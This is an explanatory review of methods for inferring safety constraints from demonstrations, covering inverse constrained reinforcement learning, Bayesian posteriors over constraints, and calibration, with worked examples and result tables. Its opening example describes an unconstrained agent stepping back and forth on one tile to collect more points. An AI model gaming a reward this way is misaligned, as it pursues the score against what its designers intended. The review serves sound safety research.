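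In one test, agents earned 3 points for each golden tile on a track and were supposed to drive clockwise. An unconstrained agent stepped back and forth on one tile to collect more points, but the learned constraints prevented this. The method and a baseline adapted from the imitation method GAIL also both matched the expert on two simulated robots that had to stay out of a region behind their starting point.

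The difference between these methods appeared when Anwar and colleagues transferred the constraints to new robots, including one with two disabled legs. Agents that used the GAIL baseline's constraints never entered the forbidden region, but they got less reward than agents trained without any constraints. The baseline had forbidden too much, which can't be detected by counting violations because an agent that never moves doesn't commit any.

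### Demonstrations of several tasks

A demonstrator with one goal visits only part of the environment. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues) therefore combines demonstrations of tasks that have different known rewards but the same constraints. A state irrelevant to one task may lie on the best path for another, and a single visit shows that it is permitted.

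In their maze test, a simulated four-legged robot had to infer the positions of the walls. The plotted 10 × 10 grid has 36 wall cells and 64 open ones. Every method in the table forbade all the wall cells, but they differed in how many open cells they forbade.

| Source of the constraint | Open cells wrongly forbidden |
|---|---|
| One task | 15 |
| Average of ten single-task constraints | 16 |
| Maximum of ten single-task constraints | 33 |
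| One constraint learned from all ten tasks | 0 |

The walls wrongly inferred from one task would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Combining the constraints afterwards didn't help, because each inference had already marked unvisited cells as forbidden.

Identifying a constraint everywhere takes far more variety. Kim and colleagues show that a sufficient condition is to have as many distinct optimal policies as state-action pairs, which means 400 policies for 100 states and four actions. They argue that identifying the constraint everywhere is unnecessary if new tasks resemble the old ones, since an agent then has little reason to enter the regions where the constraint is uncertain.

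### Is a specialised method necessary?

Most of these methods nest three optimisations, searching for a cost function c, a multiplier λ that sets how heavily to penalise c, and the best policy under the reward r − λc. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* examines whether ordinary reward inference could achieve the same result by including the constraint in the reward.

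*Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth) proves that, under certain conditions, the observer can learn the cost function c as a correction to the known reward. If multiplying any allowed cost function by a positive number gives another allowed cost function, the search for c already covers every value of the multiplier λ, so λ is redundant.

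Hugessen and colleagues tested this on five simulated robot-control tasks with five random seeds each. Plain IRL broke constraints less often than an implementation of Anwar and colleagues' method on most summary measures. An improved version also earned significantly more reward before the first violation. The most useful change was replacing a hard limit on the cost with a penalty on the cost of the demonstrator's states. Hugessen and colleagues caution that the two methods used different reinforcement learning algorithms, so the comparison doesn't establish that IRL is better in general.

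These results also provide little evidence about whether the method forbids too much. The new penalty applies only to states the demonstrator visited, so it doesn't limit the cost in other states. The tests also used the demonstrated tasks, where unnecessary constraints elsewhere would do little harm.

### Learning without known rewards

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), which does not need the demonstrators' rewards. CoCoRL assumes that all the demonstrators behave safely and that each constraint limits the expected total of a weighted sum of features.

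If two policies satisfy such a limit, any mixture of them does too. CoCoRL therefore permits exactly the policies whose expected feature totals are a weighted average of the demonstrators' totals. Suppose one driver averages 4 units of speeding and no tailgating, and another averages no speeding and 4 units of tailgating. CoCoRL permits 2 units of each but forbids 3 of each, because 3 of each might exceed a limit on their sum. It also forbids 1 of each, because it does not assume that less speeding or tailgating is safer.

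CoCoRL forbids too much by design. Lindner and colleagues prove that every policy it permits is safe, and that no larger set could guarantee this without further assumptions. If the demonstrators are optimal for varied linear rewards, the permitted set eventually contains the best safe policy for new rewards from the same distribution. The bound on how many demonstrators this takes can be large. It is about 1,060 for a true safe set with 20 corners and a 10% chance of failure.

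They also show that IRL can fail when constraints are budgets. Suppose an agent may take a dangerous shortcut at most half the time, and the best safe policy is to choose at random between the shortcut and a longer route. Any reward that makes this policy optimal must value both routes equally, so always taking the shortcut is also optimal under that reward, even though it breaks the limit.

In 10 × 10 gridworlds, CoCoRL's policies were always safe and approached the best safe return with more demonstrations, while the IRL baselines broke constraints. In a driving simulator, CoCoRL learned from left and right turns and then drove safely straight ahead. It needed about 200 demonstrations to perform well, and sometimes fell back on a controller that stopped before the intersection. Kim and colleagues object that a learner limited to mixtures of old behaviour may do very badly on a new task.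 The driving test is a counterexample, but in the gridworlds CoCoRL outperformed choosing the best demonstrated policy only when the transition probabilities changed.

### Shared constraints and different preferences

In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) infer rewards and constraints together. Their method, MOCI, assumes a known number of demonstrator types, each with its own reward weights, and one set of forbidden states for everyone. It repeatedly estimates which type produced each trajectory, updates each type's weights, and greedily adds constraints from the states that nobody visited. As in Scobee and Sastry's method, it stops when a new constraint raises the average log-likelihood by no more than a threshold.

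The main test mixed ten trajectories from an agent that liked grass with ten from one that liked rocks, and water was forbidden to both. On a 5 × 5 grid, MOCI's mean squared error for the constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a greedy method with a fixed reward and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues' method. MOCI took 0.69 seconds, the greedy method 0.29 and Anwar and colleagues' method 8.90.

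Separating the two types of demonstrator contributed little to this accuracy. Over 50 runs, the error was 0.0233 with two types and 0.0267 when MOCI treated all demonstrators as one type. MOCI's advantage over the greedy baseline may come simply from learning the reward weights. MOCI also forbade some ordinary tiles that neither agent had visited, so modelling different preferences did not stop it from forbidding too much.

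### Forbidding only what would have paid

An unvisited state is stronger evidence of a constraint if going there would have earned more reward. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) build on this idea in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. They prove that if the demonstrator is optimal, and the comparison includes the best permitted continuation, any short detour that would have earned more reward must break a constraint somewhere.

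One method learns a model of the environment from the demonstrations, makes small random changes to the demonstrator's actions, and simulates the results. It then trains a neural network to mark the more rewarding alternatives as forbidden, since the demonstrator's failure to choose them suggests a constraint. Poor alternatives provide no such evidence, so leaving them out should limit unnecessary constraints. However, the training applies to the average over each alternative path, so the network can also mark permitted states along that path as forbidden.

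In four simulated mazes, the inferred and true forbidden regions had an average overlap of 0.707 (where 1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.425 for an earlier method that also needed possibly unsafe data. This score can't show which method forbids too much, because the researchers set every method's cutoff to mark 15% of the maze as unsafe.

On five robot-control tasks, the new method reduced constraint violations by 35% to 97% relative to the earlier one. Zhang and colleagues found higher average returns on two of the tasks and a trade-off between safety and return on the other three. Lower returns could mean that the inferred constraints forbid too much, or that the agent gains less return from breaking the true constraints. These results aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

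## What does a posterior over constraints add, and how is it computed?

Unlike a single best set of constraints, a posterior over constraints gives the probability that each state is forbidden and shows which constraints are alternatives to one another. An agent can use the posterior to avoid states that are probably but not certainly forbidden, and an observer can use it to choose what to ask. Computing the posterior with a random walk usually requires planning at every step. Faster methods learn from ranked demonstrations or fit a simple distribution, but the width of the resulting distribution may not follow from Bayes' rule.

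### A corridor with two cells

In this example, calculated from the definitions, a corridor consists of two cells in a row, each with an independent 10% prior probability of being forbidden. If both cells are permitted, the demonstrator should take the corridor on half of its trips, but it takes a detour on all 50 trips.

| Forbidden cells | Posterior probability |
|---|---|
| neither | below 10⁻¹⁴ |
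| first only | 0.474 |
| second only | 0.474 |
| both | 0.053 |

The corridor is almost certainly blocked, but the observer can't tell where. Two hypotheses tie for the MAP estimate, so a search will return one cell as forbidden and the other as permitted. If it returns the first cell as forbidden, a robot that relies on the estimate will cross the second to gain 2 units of reward on a new task, although that cell is forbidden with probability 0.526. If the penalty for a violation is 10, the expected penalty is 5.3, which exceeds the gain, so a robot that uses the posterior will avoid the cell.

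The separate probabilities for each cell are not enough either. A path through both cells breaks a constraint with probability almost 1, because at least one of them must be forbidden. Treating the cells as independent would give 0.78.

The observer can also use the posterior to choose which question to ask. If the observer asks about the first cell and learns that it is permitted, the second must be forbidden. If the first is forbidden, the probability that the second is also forbidden drops to its prior value of 0.1. Asking whether the whole corridor is open would reveal nothing new.

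### Flags and a penalty

*Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) introduced Bayesian Inverse Constraint Reinforcement Learning (BICRL), which infers a posterior over constraints. BICRL takes the task reward as known and infers a binary flag for each state, which marks it as forbidden or permitted, and the size of the penalty for a violation.

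*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the likelihood of a trajectory τ using the maximum causal entropy model. With C for the set of flagged states and λ for the penalty multiplier, it is

P(τ | C, λ) = constant × Π_t exp(Q_soft,t(s_t,a_t)) / exp(V_soft,t(s_t))

Q_soft,t(s,a) = r(s,a) + λ log 1_C(s,a) + E[V_soft,t+1(s′)]

V_soft is the soft state value of the maximum causal entropy model, here with α = 1 and no discounting. The constant contains the transition probabilities, which don't depend on the constraints. The indicator 1_C(s,a) is 1 if the action leads to a permitted state and 0 if it leads to a flagged one.

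Read literally, the second line gives a forbidden action a probability of zero for any positive λ, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. Every positive λ then fits the data equally well, and a single violation rules a constraint out completely. Learning from demonstrators who make mistakes requires a finite penalty. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) uses one in a later method, where the agent receives a fixed penalty each time it breaks a "soft" constraint.

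The survey's update rule uses the posterior from each run as the prior for the next, which is correct if every run has new demonstrations. If runs reuse demonstrations, the rule counts the same evidence several times. In the sparse-prior example, 20 trips that never visited a state raised the probability that it was forbidden from 0.1 to 0.24. Ten runs on those same 20 trips would raise it to 0.9997.

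### Imperfect and incomplete demonstrations

Papadimitriou and colleagues list three advantages of BICRL over earlier methods. It can learn from partial trajectories or even unconnected state-action pairs, it can handle suboptimal demonstrations and random transitions, and its posterior can be used for active learning and robust planning. They report that BICRL inferred constraints more accurately than existing methods and produced safer policies.

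The first two advantages follow from the form of the likelihood, if the penalty is finite. Each observed choice contributes its own factor, so the observer can leave out unrecorded choices. A likelihood for whole trajectories would have to sum over every way of filling the gaps. Random transitions cause no problem because the likelihood scores the demonstrator's choices. If the demonstrator chooses a sensible action but slips into a forbidden state, the slip is not evidence that the state is permitted.

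One deliberate violation is enough to prevent a method that infers hard constraints from learning a rule. Scobee and Sastry stress that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, and they leave rules that people only generally obey to future work.

A finite penalty can account for occasional violations of a constraint. In the earlier example, routes A, B and C have returns of −1, −2 and −4, so with α = 1 and no constraints, the demonstrator should take A on 71% of trips. If it instead takes B 19 times and A once, the single trip along A rules out a hard constraint on A. With a soft constraint, the best-fitting penalty on A is 3.8, which makes the demonstrations about 300 million times as likely as they are without any constraint.

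If the demonstrator never took route A, the likelihood would keep rising as the penalty grew. The demonstrations would then set only a rough lower limit on the penalty, and the prior would determine how large it could be.

### What an average should contain

The survey gives two summaries of the posterior: the MAP estimate, and the expected values of the flags C and the penalty λ. Reporting these expected values separately can mislead an agent that multiplies them together.

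Suppose a state is equally likely to be forbidden, with a penalty of 10, or permitted. The penalty has no effect when the state is permitted, so its value there comes from the prior, which might be centred on 50. The expected penalty per visit is 5, because the penalty applies only when the state is forbidden. Multiplying the average flag (1 if forbidden, 0 if permitted) by the average penalty wrongly gives 0.5 × 30 = 15. Planning with the posterior-mean reward gives the highest expected return, and computing that reward requires averaging the product of the flag and the penalty.

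### What one step requires

A walk over flags and a penalty can use two kinds of move, as Papadimitriou and Brown's later algorithm does. Applied to BICRL's likelihood, a step goes as follows:

1. Choose a state and flip its flag, or add Gaussian noise to the penalty.
2. Change the rewards in the decision process to match the proposal.
3. Compute the soft values by dynamic programming, working backwards from the last time step.
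4. Multiply the probabilities of the observed choices by the prior probability of the proposal.
5. Compare this product with its previous value, and accept or reject the proposal by the usual MCMC rule.

The sampler has to repeat the third step for almost every proposal. PolicyWalk's shortcut of keeping the old optimal policy doesn't work for soft values, because even a tiny change in the penalty alters the probability of every action that could lead to a violation.

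This is practical in a small environment. With 100 states, four actions, deterministic transitions and 50 time steps, dynamic programming takes about 20,000 operations, so 10,000 proposals take about 200 million operations. But in a continuous environment, the agent may have to train a neural network for each proposal, and the set of possible flags is no longer finite. The survey describes extending BICRL to continuous domains as an open problem.

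Papadimitriou and colleagues also propose Hierarchical BICRL, which infers constraints separately in parts of the environment and then combines them. They report that it is accurate and computationally efficient. Dividing the environment could help because each part has far fewer possible sets of constraints. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to choose which of 100 states to flag, but only 1,024 in each region if the environment divides into ten regions of ten states.

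However, constraints in different regions can depend on each other. In the corridor example, if the two cells belonged to different regions, neither region alone would contain the whole explanation for the detour. A local method also has to assume a value for leaving each region, which depends on the constraints elsewhere.

### Why the 2007 mixing theorem doesn't carry over

The theorem for PolicyWalk relies on a lemma that compares the density at two points in a cube with the density at points between them. A flag is either 0 or 1, so there are no points between two sets of flags and the lemma does not apply.

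The bound of e^b draws for rejection sampling still holds with flags, where b is the range of the log-likelihood. But a constraint matters only if the penalty is large, which also makes b large. For penalties between 0 and P, k observed choices and a Boltzmann demonstrator, a calculation like the one for rewards gives

b ≤ 2αkγP/(1−γ).

This bound is 18,000 for a penalty of up to 100, ten choices, α = 1 and γ = 0.9. A hard constraint has no finite bound. The theorem requires small rewards, but constraint inference mostly involves large penalties.

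As with rewards, a useless bound doesn't prove that sampling is slow. The corridor example has two equally probable explanations, and a walk that flips one flag at a time has to pass between them. Removing the only constraint would open the corridor, which the demonstrations make extremely unlikely, so the walk must forbid the second cell before it permits the first. With a prior probability of 0.1 for each flag, it accepts the extra constraint one time in nine, and crossing between explanations takes about 19n steps, where n is the number of flags. For 100 flags, that is 1,900 steps, or about 19,900 if the prior probability is 0.01.

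A sparse prior, which protects against unnecessary constraints, can therefore slow the walk. Adding a move that turns one flag off and another on at the same time would remove this barrier. But moving between explanations that differ in many flags could still be hard, and Papadimitriou and Brown don't prove a bound on the number of steps their algorithm needs.

### Learning constraints from ranked groups

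Papadimitriou and Brown avoid planning by asking a different question of the demonstrator. Their method, Preference-Based Bayesian Inverse Constraint Reinforcement Learning (PBICRL), learns from groups of demonstrations that a person has ranked as, for example, good, bad and very bad. Each state has a vector of features φ(s), and the reward is

R(s) = (w_n + c ∘ w_p) · φ(s),

where w_n contains the known weights, c contains one flag for each feature, w_p contains the penalty weights, and ∘ multiplies matching entries. Unlike a single shared penalty, this allows some violations to be much worse than others.

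The likelihood modifies the Bradley-Terry model. Let x_i be the mean reward per step of trajectory i, multiplied by a coefficient β that plays the role of α. If i belongs to a better group than j, the likelihood contains the factor

exp(x_i − m) / (exp(x_i − m) + exp(x_j)),

where m is a margin for that pair of groups. With m = 0 this is the ordinary model. With a positive margin, the factor reaches one half only when x_i exceeds x_j by m.

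The margin is useful because an order alone carries little information about severity. Suppose one trajectory is good and two others are bad, with the third slightly worse than the second. Even with all three pairwise preferences, the ordinary likelihood treats the gap between first and second the same as the gap between second and third, so the best fit makes them equal. Papadimitriou and Brown therefore ask the person how the gaps compare, infer the constraints under several sets of margins, and keep the margins that reproduce the stated ratio.

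Each step of the random walk flips one flag or adds Gaussian noise to one weight, and then compares the likelihoods. The printed acceptance rule uses the same symbol for the likelihood and its logarithm, and works only if its ratio is a ratio of likelihoods, not of their logarithms. With four features and three groups of 60 trajectories, evaluating a proposal takes 720 multiplications to find the mean rewards and then 10,800 comparisons.

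### Results with ranked groups

Papadimitriou and Brown first tested PBICRL on a simulated point that moves towards a goal and should avoid an orange region and a red one, with true penalties of 10 and 100. Without margins, the method correctly identified which features were constraints, while an earlier preference method without flags also penalized features that should have had no penalty. They then added margins from a simulated expert, with the gap between bad and very bad trajectories set at about four times the gap between good and bad ones. This improved the inferred penalties significantly, but the ratio came from the true rewards, so the test doesn't show how well the method works with a person's rough estimate.

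In a second test, two simulated running robots received a penalty for passing a fixed position. PBICRL had to infer both the position and the size of the penalty. The comparison method, Inverse Constraint Learning (ICL), alternates between inferring the constraint and training a policy. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Robot | Constraint at | ICL squared error | PBICRL squared error | ICL time (seconds) | PBICRL time (seconds) |
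|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 8 | 69.74 | 0.073 | 20,650 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 10 | 103.37 | 0.20 | 22,703 | 3,165 |

ICL's errors show that the constraint it inferred ruled out far too much. A squared error of 69.74 corresponds to a distance of about 8.4. Papadimitriou and Brown note that ICL tends to place the constraint near the starting positions, where an agent that obeyed it could hardly move forward.

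The comparison favours PBICRL because the two methods received different information. PBICRL had 100 demonstrations labelled good and 100 labelled bad, while ICL had 200 labelled good, some of which broke the constraint. Bad examples show directly where violations begin. PBICRL was six to seven times as fast, somewhat less than the "order of magnitude" reported in the paper.

### What PBICRL's uncertainty means

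The experiments measure the accuracy of the MAP estimates. They don't test whether the posterior's probabilities are calibrated, for example whether about 90% of the features assigned a 90% probability of being constraints are constraints. The algorithm as printed gives several reasons to doubt that the probabilities are calibrated.

The sampler compares only likelihoods, which amounts to using a flat, unbounded prior on the penalty weights. When a flag is off, its weight has no effect and can drift without limit. The integral of the posterior is then infinite, and the proportion of time the flag is on isn't a valid probability. MAP estimation hides this problem but creates another, because a constraint with a weight of zero has the same effect as no constraint. Switching a flag on and choosing the best weight can therefore never make the fit worse. The flags help the search mainly by letting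 it set a penalty to exactly zero, which a Gaussian step would almost never do.

Putting bounds on the weights would give a proper posterior, but that posterior would depend on the bounds. If the data determine a penalty to within a few units, widening a uniform prior from 100 to 1,000 units lowers the odds that the feature is a constraint by a factor of ten.

The grouped likelihood also counts the same judgements many times. The person assigns 180 trajectories to three groups, and the method turns these labels into 10,800 preferences that it treats as independent. If the labels carry about as much information as 180 independent comparisons, the posterior's standard deviation will be too small by a factor of about 7.7 (√60).

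With a margin of m = 2.9, one of the values in the point experiment, two equally good trajectories each have a probability of 0.05 of beating the other. These probabilities sum to 0.10, but they should sum to one if one trajectory must beat the other. The formula makes sense if a third answer, "no clear difference", takes the remaining 0.90. A full model would then also use pairs from the same group as evidence that their rewards are similar, but PBICRL leaves those pairs out.

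For fixed flags and margins, the preference likelihood is log-concave in the penalty weights. The posterior therefore has one log-concave piece for each combination of flags, which makes 16 pieces for four features. With a proper prior, researchers could sample each piece separately and check the walk against the result, although the number of pieces doubles with each extra feature.

### Variational constraint inference

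Variational Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning (VICRL), introduced by Liu and colleagues (2023), replaces the random walk with an optimisation and works with continuous states and actions. According to the survey, the method gives each state-action pair a number φ between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). A neural network outputs a Beta distribution for φ, and the cost of the pair is 1 − φ.

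The width of this distribution is supposed to distinguish not knowing φ from being confident that φ has an intermediate value. A Beta(1,1) distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, which represents ignorance about φ. A Beta(50,50) distribution has the same mean of 0.5 but a standard deviation of only 0.05, so φ is probably close to 0.5.

Training maximises the usual variational objective, except that Liu and colleagues replace the single KL divergence from the prior with a sum over the state-action pairs in the data, to make it easier to train in small batches. If this sum counts repeated pairs, the distribution, like AVRIL's, stops narrowing as evidence accumulates.

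A simplified case shows the size of the effect. If one pair occurs N times in the demonstrations, the prior is uniform and the normaliser is ignored, each occurrence adds log φ to the log-likelihood, so Bayes' rule gives a Beta(N+1,1) distribution. After 100 occurrences, its mean is 0.99 and its standard deviation is 0.01. If the divergence is also counted once per occurrence, the best distribution is Beta(2,1) however often the pair occurs, with a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.24. Counting the divergence only once for each distinct pair would avoid this, as would dividing it by the number of repetitions.

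If a method uses only the posterior mean, the posterior's width does not affect the agent, even if that width is correctly calibrated. Subramanian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that Bayesian methods for this problem return the mean constraint as a point estimate. An agent would therefore treat Beta(1,1) and Beta(50,50) the same, since both have mean 0.5.

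### Choosing a level of confidence

Subramanian and colleagues' method lets the user choose a confidence level ξ and aims to return a constraint that is, with that confidence, at least as restrictive as the true one. It also models permission with a Beta distribution, but for whole trajectories, and uses the 1 − ξ quantile instead of the mean.

The simplified model of a single pair shows how the choice affects the result.

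| Times seen | Mean permission | Permission at ξ = 0.9 | Permission at ξ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

With little data, the method forbids almost everything, and a higher confidence level makes it more restrictive. It is overly cautious by design, but becomes less so where there are more demonstrations. The user can apply the same calculation to decide when to stop collecting them. In this model, 21 observations are enough for a permission level of 0.9 at 90% confidence.

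In the actual method, a neural network computes the Beta parameters by combining signals from all the state-action pairs in a trajectory. According to the survey, the network's structure makes the parameters grow with the number of demonstrations, so the distribution narrows. This alone does not ensure that it narrows at the right rate. A direct test of calibration would use many problems with known constraints and check whether, at ξ = 0.9, the inferred constraint is at least as restrictive as the true one in at least 90% of them.

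Xu and Liu (2024), whose method the survey also describes, randomly switch off parts of the constraint network to produce several versions of it, and measure uncertainty by how much the versions' predictions differ. If every version gives a trajectory a 50% chance of being permitted, the measure is zero. If half the versions give it a 100% chance and half give it 0%, the average is still 50%, but the measure reaches its maximum of log 2. Only the second case suggests that finding out the correct answer would reduce uncertainty about the constraint.

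Xu and Liu then reduce this disagreement by also training on trajectories from a generator. The generator learned from the existing data and the known rewards, so its trajectories contain no new observations of the demonstrator. They may help the network generalise, but the versions could also come to agree on a wrong constraint.
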